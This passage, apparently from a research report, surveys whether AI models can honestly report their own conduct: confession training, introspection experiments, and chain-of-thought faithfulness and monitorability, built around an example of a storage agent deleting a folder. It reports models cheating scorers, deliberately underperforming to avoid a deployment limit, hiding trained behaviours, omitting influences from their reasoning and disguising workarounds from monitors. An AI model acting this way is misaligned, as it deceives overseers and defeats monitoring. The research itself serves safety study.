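OpenAI has tried to make such reports more honest by training models directly for honesty. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, when prompted by a system message, follows its main answer with a second output called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

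During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats can keep the reward it got by cheating and earn more by admitting it. In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, and it reported in the confession that it had not complied.

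In theory, the truth is usually easier to support than a lie. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical programming task where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the scorer. Cheating earns more reward on average in the main answer, but in the confession the model can show how it cheated. If the scorer accepts this more than half the time, honesty earns more than a second deception would.

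In an experiment that supports this, OpenAI trained a model's main answers and its confessions against the same weak scorer, which was bad at counting words. The model became better at fooling the scorer with its main answers, but it eventually confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied.

The theory is less convincing for breaches that are hard to explain. Suppose a scorer would notice an omitted breach in 1% of cases, but would misunderstand a truthful account of it and mark it down in 5%. Training would then reward leaving the breach out. To avoid this, the scorer would need to recognise many of the breaches that the confessions are supposed to reveal.

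Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average 4.4% probability that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess. As defined, this is a share of all test runs, not just those in which the model broke an instruction. If it had broken an instruction in 40% of runs, for example, it would have failed to confess in 11% of those. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake.

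These rates come from OpenAI's own tests, and the company calls the work a proof of concept. The closest related evidence comes from a different method. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used 385 simple factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, to train models to say truthfully whether their previous answer was right. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), this also made models more willing to admit hidden objectives that researchers had given them. That supports the idea that training models to admit simple errors can make them more candid about more serious matters, but it does not replicate OpenAI's rates.

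### What a confession can miss

Investigators can learn more from a model's confessions about what it did than about why it did it. In one test, the model is warned that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After further training, its confessions appeared to get worse on this test. Barak and colleagues read them and found that the model often admitted submitting wrong answers, but not that it did so to stay below the limit.

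They also compared confessions with the chain of thought as evidence of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought. The confession's fixed format may be part of the reason, since a model can answer honestly about every instruction on its list and still omit a problem the list doesn't cover.

In the storage case, a confession could help if the model had evidence of the breach. If the delete command had returned "212 files removed", the model could compare that with the fifty drafts it had seen and report that it had probably deleted too much. If the command had returned nothing, everything in the model's input would suggest that it had removed a folder full of drafts, so it would honestly report that it had followed the request.

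A model also cannot confess to a cause that it does not represent. Training might have made it slightly more likely to choose broad commands without giving it any information about that tendency. The model could mention the saved note about whole folders, because the note was in its input, but that would not prove that the note had made a difference. The company could test that by replaying Monday's input many times with and without the note, and comparing how often the agent deleted the folder.

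## Can a model observe its own internal states?

People often explain their own behaviour confidently and wrongly. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen based on the quality of the fabric. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

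Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. In one study, memorising certain words changed participants' later answers to unrelated questions. The researchers asked the participants which words had influenced them, and asked people who had not taken part to guess. The outsiders' guesses closely matched the participants' explanations, but did not match the words that had an effect. The participants seemed to be explaining their own answers with the same common-sense theories that the outsiders used.

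A model's account of its conduct needs the same comparison. The answer the model gave on Tuesday in the storage case may be correct, but if another model could have written it from the same transcript, it provides no evidence beyond the transcript. It would do so only if the model could draw on its own internal processing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for such access as mixed.

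### What would count as introspection?

Part of the disagreement is about how to define introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) offers the most permissive definition. Under this "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In the paper's example, Google's Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants, then judged from the sentence whether its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was high or low. A correct answer qualified because the temperature had affected the sentence, and the sentence had affected the judgement.

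Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else in the room. Song and colleagues therefore require a process that gives information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same or less computation and no special knowledge of the situation.

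Without the condition on computing, no self-report would ever outperform every outsider, because an outsider with a copy of the model and unlimited computing could in principle work out anything about it. Under this definition, a model introspects if it has a shortcut that outsiders lack. The coding agents that Xu and colleagues questioned about their own runs had no obvious shortcut, since an observer model with the same record did almost as well.

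Song and colleagues then repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google. They asked the models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance. An investigator who needs the temperature should get it from the operator's records.

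In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) say that a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. By this test, "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is probably not introspective even when it is true, because the training data or the prompt is likely to contain it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), an Anthropic study, sets four conditions for a model's report of its internal state to count as introspective awareness. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state changed. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that infers something is wrong from its own odd replies does not qualify. Lastly, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports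 it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the push may have produced the word without any such representation. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

### How concept injection works

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. In concept injection, Lindsey's main method, a researcher changes these numbers without changing the text, then asks the model whether it notices anything. Because the researcher made the change, they know the right answer in advance, which no investigator of a real incident does.

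The first step is to find a pattern for a concept. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. A real model has thousands of numbers at each layer, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the activations for bread were (4, 1, 7) and the average was (3, 1, 2), the pattern for bread would be (1, 0, 5).

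The second step is to add this pattern to the activations while the model processes unrelated text. At an injection strength of 2, the added pattern would be (2, 0, 10). In the text, the model reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The text ends with the question "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about.

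The third step is to grade the answer. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, and names the right concept. The report must come before any mention of the concept. Otherwise the model could write "bread" and then infer from its own output that this concept had been injected.

In control trials with no injection, Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 attempts. As a second control, Lindsey injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The models did not say yes more often, so the injections were not simply making them agreeable.

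At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. A "yes" from the model is therefore much more informative than a "no". If a researcher injects a concept on half of the trials and the model misses 80% of them, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. Later models may do better, since Opus 4.1 dates from 2025 and the most capable models in the study, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, were also the best at this task.

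The answers were less reliable in other respects. According to the 2026 version of Lindsey's paper, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting any thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Opus 4.1 also described injected thoughts in vivid detail, saying, for example, that they stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments, because the experiment verifies only whether the model detected a thought and named the right concept. When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

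### Did you mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments used a question closer to one an investigator would ask. Lindsey asked a model which word a sentence brought to mind, but wrote the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey then injected the pattern for bread into the activations for the original sentence, before the reply. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often, but injecting the same pattern after the reply did not have a similar effect. The visible text was identical in every version, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its internal state from before the reply.

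This is good evidence that an after-the-fact account can draw on more than the words in the log. It also shows how such an account can be wrong. When the model accepted "bread" as intentional, it made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind, although the real reason was that Lindsey had put it there.

In the storage case, the model might therefore have some signal on Tuesday if random sampling had picked an unlikely command. But the experiment used single words, so the effect may not extend to a long run with many tool calls.

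### Noticing an oddity without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran it on models including Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B. The table shows their results beside Lindsey's. The ranges for Qwen and Llama cover injections at different layers and count only coherent answers. The studies used different injection strengths and concepts, so the table does not rank the models.

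| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At least about 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with its refusal tendency removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

A model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% could still, by luck, produce no false alarms in 30 trials. For 100 trials, the equivalent rate is about 3%.

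Qwen and Llama often correctly reported that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one. Qwen made 4,733 such wrong guesses, and 74.8% of them were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, everyday words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is.

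Lederman and Mahowald found further support in an experiment that changed the model's first reply from the original "Ok." to the concept itself, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. This clue helped Qwen guess the injected concept more than it helped it notice the injection. With both the clue and an injection, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, while its rate of detection rose by at most 11.4.

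Qwen also agreed with many false statements in the control tests. At one setting where it did well on the main test, it claimed 29% of the time, under injection, to feel as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections more often than it made either of these claims, so the main result holds at that setting. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, which suggests that much of its agreement there had nothing to do with introspection.

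Lederman and Mahowald compare their findings to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people correctly sense that something is unusual but invent a story about what it was. A model's explanation of a real incident could mix the two in the same way. When a model says "Something went wrong when I ran that command", it might be reporting a real signal, but the cause it then gives might be invented, like the answer "apple".

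### Surface cues and the limits of behavioural tests

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the detection is introspective. A model might have a general ability to notice oddness, and so detect strange text as readily as strange activations. To test this, they added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

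When Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injected thought" or "no injection", they detected real injections at a fair rate, much as Claude had. But they also reported injected thoughts when the researchers had altered only the prompt. The researchers then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened, so neither could reliably distinguish a change to its activations from a change to its input.

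This result seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's. A stray "Bread." is also strange text, yet it produced no false alarms in their two models when nothing was injected. The difference may arise because one misplaced word is much less strange than an instruction to be obsessed. It may also arise because Lederman and Mahowald used larger models. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they found that their own models' answers depended on the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

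Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models learn to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. In one test, the labels largely followed whether a sentence described unethical behaviour, so a model could succeed by judging the sentence. When they shuffled the original labels to break this link, accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the input words did about as well as the model.

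Singh and colleagues' deeper objection is that no behavioural test could establish whether a model introspects. Everything a language model does uses its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive computes that label from its internal state, but nobody would call this introspection. They reserve the term for a second-order process, one whose input is a representation of another of the model's computations. Researchers would have to find such a process inside the model to show that it exists.

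Macar and colleagues traced the detection of injected patterns in Gemma to two groups of components. One group promotes the answer "no" by default. The other responds to injected patterns and suppresses the first group, which lets the model answer "yes". Naming the concept relies on largely separate components in later layers, which fits the many guesses of "apple". The version of the model that has had only its initial training lacks the detection circuit, and it reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one.

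Singh and colleagues welcome this work but say it does not show whether the circuit monitors the model's own thinking or just reacts to anomalies. A later paper, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), supports the first reading with evidence that models process information about an internal state and regulate its expression before they answer. The dispute matters for theories of machine minds, but an investigator can largely set it aside, because a circuit that responds at the right times is useful in either case.

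When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. Training models to deny having thoughts had apparently been suppressing correct reports. If a model tells an investigator "I have no insight into my own processing", that may therefore be a trained phrase, and it is poor evidence that the model has no usable signal about its internal states.

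### States that a model carries but does not report

A researcher can often find information in a model's activations that the model does not report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a pattern into one, and asked the model which one they had altered. A tendency to say yes doesn't help with this question, and random guessing is correct 11.1% of the time.

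The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations from outside. Early in the model's training, the activations already contained the information needed to find the altered sentence, but the model could not yet report it. The probe found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of its basic training, the model had learned to identify the sentence 89.6% of the time, and the probe scored 99.1%.

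Rubin and colleagues argue that the high score of 89.6% may reflect an easy task. The probe scored 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights. An injection this strong leaves a trace that spreads through the network by itself, so success does not imply a general ability to inspect internal processing. Placing the injection a few layers later cut the trained model's score to 37.7%.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour, and that researchers could still detect the state at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could also learn to name the state without error. But no way of asking led the model to report the state more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. If a state can influence behaviour without appearing in the model's answers, an investigator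 cannot rule out a cause just because the model doesn't mention it.

### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

Another line of research asks models to predict their own behaviour, which researchers can check by running them. Binder and colleagues asked models, for example, what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be, and did not let them write out any reasoning first. Before training on this task, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.

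The researchers then trained GPT-4o to predict the behaviour of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same examples that Llama had been trained on. Llama still predicted its own behaviour better, by 17 percentage points. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match. But the models failed to predict their own behaviour on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. The successes might also come from a limited method, in which the model works out its reply internally and then reports the second character.

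Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself well because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. A fair test of introspection would therefore compare the model's predictions about itself with a nearly identical model's predictions about it.

One study tested 21 open-weight models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. It measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better. The two methods agreed only weakly. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of an otherwise identical model whose training had started from different random numbers. The models answered the grammar questions well, but apparently without drawing on the knowledge they use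 to produce sentences.

This makes better self-prediction weaker evidence of introspection, but it does not refute Binder and colleagues, who trained their models for the task. Lindsey accepts that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, but suggests calling it self-modelling rather than introspection.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their taxonomy. A model's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. Policy introspection means computing some property of this policy, such as the second word of a reply, without first producing the reply. Mechanistic introspection also involves the model's parameters, and includes reports about its activations or circuits. They describe mechanistic introspection as very limited even in large models, and do not test it.

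The test suite Introspect-Bench has four tasks. A model predicts a particular word in its next reply, predicts the choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning, identifies which of five wordings of a question led to a given reply, and writes clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a secret word. Without special training, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The result extends the self-prediction advantage to newer models, but the objection about twins remains because the comparison was with different models.

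Matching a reply to its question is the task closest to an investigator's work, because it involves working back from an output to what produced it. Random guessing would score 20%. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 60.7%. The other nine models scored between 36% and 47%, so they picked a wrong question more often than the right one, even though the right one was among the options.

The best result for a recent model came from the dilemma task, where GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that models have access to their longer-term behaviour. A simpler possibility is that a model asked for a prediction may just consider the question more carefully. Their own analysis of a smaller Qwen model suggests this, because the request made that model spread its attention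 more widely over the dilemma.

### Can models report tendencies they have learned?

The most encouraging results concern general tendencies. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights between −100 and +100 for five features, such as ceiling height and natural light. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights. The researchers then asked each model, in a new session that contained no choices, how heavily it was weighting each feature.

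The correlation between the weights the models reported and those they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, scored close to zero, so common sense cannot explain the result. After training on correct reports for half of the characters, the models reached about 0.75 on the other half. They also became better at reporting weights that nobody had trained into them, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

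People can do about as well on this kind of task. Plunkett and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a correlation of about 0.80 between people's reported and actual weights, so Nisbett and Wilson's results do not show that people are always wrong about themselves. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and a correlation of 0.75 means they account for about 56%. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected. Learning to choose by certain weights may have taught the models to state those weights without introspection.

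Training can also help a model disclose tendencies that other training has taught it to hide. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, to train a single add-on that makes a version describe its habit. They then tested the add-on on 56 other models that had learned both a worrying behaviour and not to disclose it. An automated investigator using the add-on included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

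On two models that deliberately underperformed in tests, the add-on produced claims of underperformance in 33.0% of answers, but it also did this in 15.8% of answers from models that did not underperform. On a model trained to exploit a scoring model's flaws, like the one that Cooney and colleagues questioned, it brought out 16 of 52 learned behaviours, while the model's answers without it revealed two. It never stated the purpose behind all these behaviours, which was to get high scores from the scoring model. An investigator would have learned a lot about what the model tends to do without being told the reason for it.

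### From a planted concept to the cause of a decision

In laboratory tests, a model has to report something that is present in its activations, but an investigator wants to know what affected a past decision. Suppose the model in the storage case could correctly report that the order to free up space was active in its processing when it wrote the delete command. If replays showed that it deleted the folder in 30 of 100 runs with the order and 29 of 100 without it, the order would have made almost no difference to the decision, even though the model's report was correct.

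Injected concepts are also easier to notice than ordinary causes, because the researcher adds a strong pattern that doesn't belong and usually tells the model to look for it. A file list that stops at fifty names, a saved note or a badly worded request would not stand out in this way, because the model receives each as normal input. An ability to detect anomalies would be most useful if someone had tampered with the model itself, but tampering is probably a rare cause of incidents such as a deleted folder.

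The delay between a model's state and its report also matters. In an injection experiment, the model reports on a state that is active as it answers or was active a few lines earlier. When an investigator asks on Tuesday about Monday's conversation, there may be no trace of Monday's state left to report on if the model has changed or the system prompt is missing.

Self-prediction suggests a better way to question a model. An investigator could ask whether the model would still have deleted the folder without the saved note, or with the full list of files, rather than ask why it deleted the folder. Replays can check these answers, and a model that is available for questioning can usually be replayed too. The model's answers are then mainly a quick way to choose which replays to run first.

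The investigator can also use outsiders, as Nisbett and Wilson did, by having another model read the same transcript and make the same predictions without seeing the first model's answers. If the first model's predictions match the replays clearly more often, its account deserves some weight beyond that of a well-informed guess. If the two do equally well, the first model's account gives the investigator another reading of the transcript but no inside information.

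## Does a model's written reasoning show why it acted?

On Monday evening, the model in the storage case listed the Harbour folder, wrote its reasoning, and then issued the delete command. Suppose the reasoning was "All fifty files are drafts. Removing the folder is the simplest way to clear them." Unlike Tuesday's answer, this text was in the model's input when it wrote the command, so it could have helped cause the deletion. Nobody had complained yet, so no investigator's question could have influenced the wording.

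Many researchers treat such text as an explanation of what the model did. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent research papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did. Barez and colleagues think this is a mistake, because the text can omit a cause or justify a choice the model had already made. The two sentences from Monday mention neither the standing order to free up space nor the saved note about whole folders. Perhaps neither had any effect, or perhaps one did and the model never wrote it down.

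### Why models write things down

A language model produces each token by passing information through its layers once, from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token, which becomes input for the next pass. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem.

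Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that any sufficiently long chain of steps must pass through the written text at some point. Suppose the storage agent had to work out how much space the account needed, add up the sizes of the drafts, find that they were too small, and look for something bigger to delete. If that was too much for the model to do in a single pass, some of it should appear in the written reasoning.

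Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity, in which a model writes out its reasoning by habit but could manage without doing so. Reasoning written out of habit is weaker evidence, because the model may not follow the habit every time. Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, it only has to write some of it, and could leave out the part that would matter most to an investigator.

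### How a hint experiment works

Researchers test for omissions in a model's written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that influences its answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with misleading cues, such as sample questions whose right answers were always in the same position. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention the cues.

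*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used a later version of the method. In this version, a researcher asks a model a chemistry question with four options, and it answers B. The researcher then repeats the question, adding that a Stanford professor of chemistry believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model now answers C, the researcher assumes that the hint changed its answer and reads the reasoning. The reasoning counts as faithful if the model wrote that it was deferring to the professor, and as unfaithful if it gave a chemical argument for C without mentioning the professor.

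Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Five kinds of hint added text to the prompt, and together they moved the answer to the hinted option 10,276 times. Young then used two methods to decide how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to a single AI judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
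| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about hints attributed to a professor. The keyword method accepted any reasoning that contained a phrase such as "professor said", and sent only the remaining cases to the panel. The single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that wrote "the professor says C, but let me work it out" could therefore pass under the keyword method and fail under the single judge. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that faithfulness is not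 an objective property that a single number can capture.

The same problem affects the best-known rates. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. If an expert told a court that a model's reasoning was "39% faithful", that figure would depend as much on the test as on the model.

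By the single judge's count, the rates also varied by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained almost none of the variation, so an investigator can't estimate one model's rate from that of another model of similar size.

The kind of influence may be a better guide to whether a model will mention it. In Young's results, the single judge found that models acknowledged hints about cheating more often than hints that appealed to authority or consistency. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The saved note in the storage case, "prefers whole folders removed", looks like helpful information about the customer, so a model might follow it without mentioning it. Its absence from the model's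 reasoning on Monday is therefore only weak evidence that it had no influence.

### When the task is too hard to do silently

The hints in these experiments, such as "the answer is C", are so easy to use that a model doesn't need to write about them. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested what happens when a hint takes some work to use.

METR gave three models maths problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was unlikely. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others took several steps to work out. One was an email exchange containing a brainteaser. Its solution was 11, and according to another email, adding 4 to it would give the target answer, 15.

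METR first measured how well each model could solve a clue without writing any reasoning. It then examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning. Models plausibly failed both to show their main steps and to mention the clue in only three of these runs, and METR thinks it may have mislabeled those three.

This standard was looser than the one in the hint experiments. A model could still pass if it wrote that it had seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2 and add 7, because the calculation was visible even though the dream story was false. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even with difficult clues. Investigators can therefore trust the steps shown in a chain of thought more than its account of where those steps came from.

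METR also built an automatic detector, which read the reasoning and the answer without seeing whether the prompt contained a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well with the easiest clues, so reasoning that omits a cause may still contain evidence of it. For example, it is suspicious if a model works on a problem without success and then suddenly produces the right answer.

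Even with those rates, a flag would be less reliable if the conduct were rare. If a model used a clue in 100 of 10,000 runs, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the others, so only about one flag in five would be correct. METR also tested models from 2025 and used an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably. Its detector was set up to look for a known kind of conduct, but an investigator may not know what kind to look for.

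### Which part of an incident needed writing?

Incidents that need long planning, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are much more like METR's difficult clues than incidents that need little or none. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' reasoning was the main evidence of their motive. Deleting a folder, by contrast, takes one command, and a chatbot needs no plan to agree too readily with a distressed user. The chatbot's reasoning, if it wrote any, may not show what made it so agreeable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports very low scores on a test of whether reasoning reveals sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user.

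Even when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, the transcript may leave out the one cause the investigator is usually interested in. An agent may have to write out how to break into a server, but it could choose the target without writing anything. The transcript would then be excellent evidence of how the agent broke in but poor evidence of why it chose that server. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark called MonitorBench that supports this distinction. Monitors had more trouble detecting a planted cue when it mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps.

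In the storage case, the standing order to free up space could have affected the agent's choice in either way. If the agent needed 7 gigabytes, found that the drafts took up only 2 and chose the folder because it took up 8, its reasoning would probably contain some of those figures. Their absence would be fair evidence that the agent did no such calculation. But the order could also have made the model slightly more inclined to choose a broad command, and then there would be no calculation to write down.

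### Newer models write less

Much of the recent research measures monitorability, which OpenAI defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually another model, and it might predict whether the agent cheated or relied on a hint. Reasoning can be unfaithful in places and still support good predictions.

OpenAI assembled 13 evaluations in 2025 and found that monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only actions and final outputs in almost every setting. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while their original reasoning was still in the input. The reasoning that the models wrote before answering helped the monitor more than the answers did. If the storage company's developer can see the reasoning behind Tuesday's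 answer, it may reveal more than the answer does.

The most important later results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitoring score depends on both the harmful cases a monitor catches and the harmless ones it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that omitted or weakened the evidence, including more traces that were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap between the models mostly disappeared for longer traces.

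An empty reasoning field in a log may mean that the interface withheld the reasoning or that the model wrote almost none, and only the developer is likely to know which.

Even with long reasoning, two sets of tests still showed a gap between the reasons Astra gave and what influenced its answers. In one, a group of health questions called Patient Opinion, a planted change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers overall, but the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Suppose a patient's opinion raised the number of replies recommending a treatment from 60 in 100 to 75. At least 15 of the 75 would be due to the opinion, but all 75 might contain the same respectable medical argument, so reading any one of them would not show whether the opinion had caused its recommendation.

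Some results were better for Astra. Its final answers to the Patient Opinion questions cited the planted change more often than Sol's did, and monitors that saw only actions and outputs performed better with Astra overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. In some coding tests, however, Astra described a workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but an investigator who searched the transcript for words like "bypass" would have missed the workaround.

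Other developers report similar difficulties. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, and that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Press reports suggested that Astra has a "looped" design, which lets it reason more before it needs to write anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

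Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. METR's result depended on tasks that models could not do without written reasoning, and there will be fewer of those. An investigator should therefore find out what the specific model can do without writing, because a finding about a 2025 model may no longer apply.

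### Replies, summaries and translations

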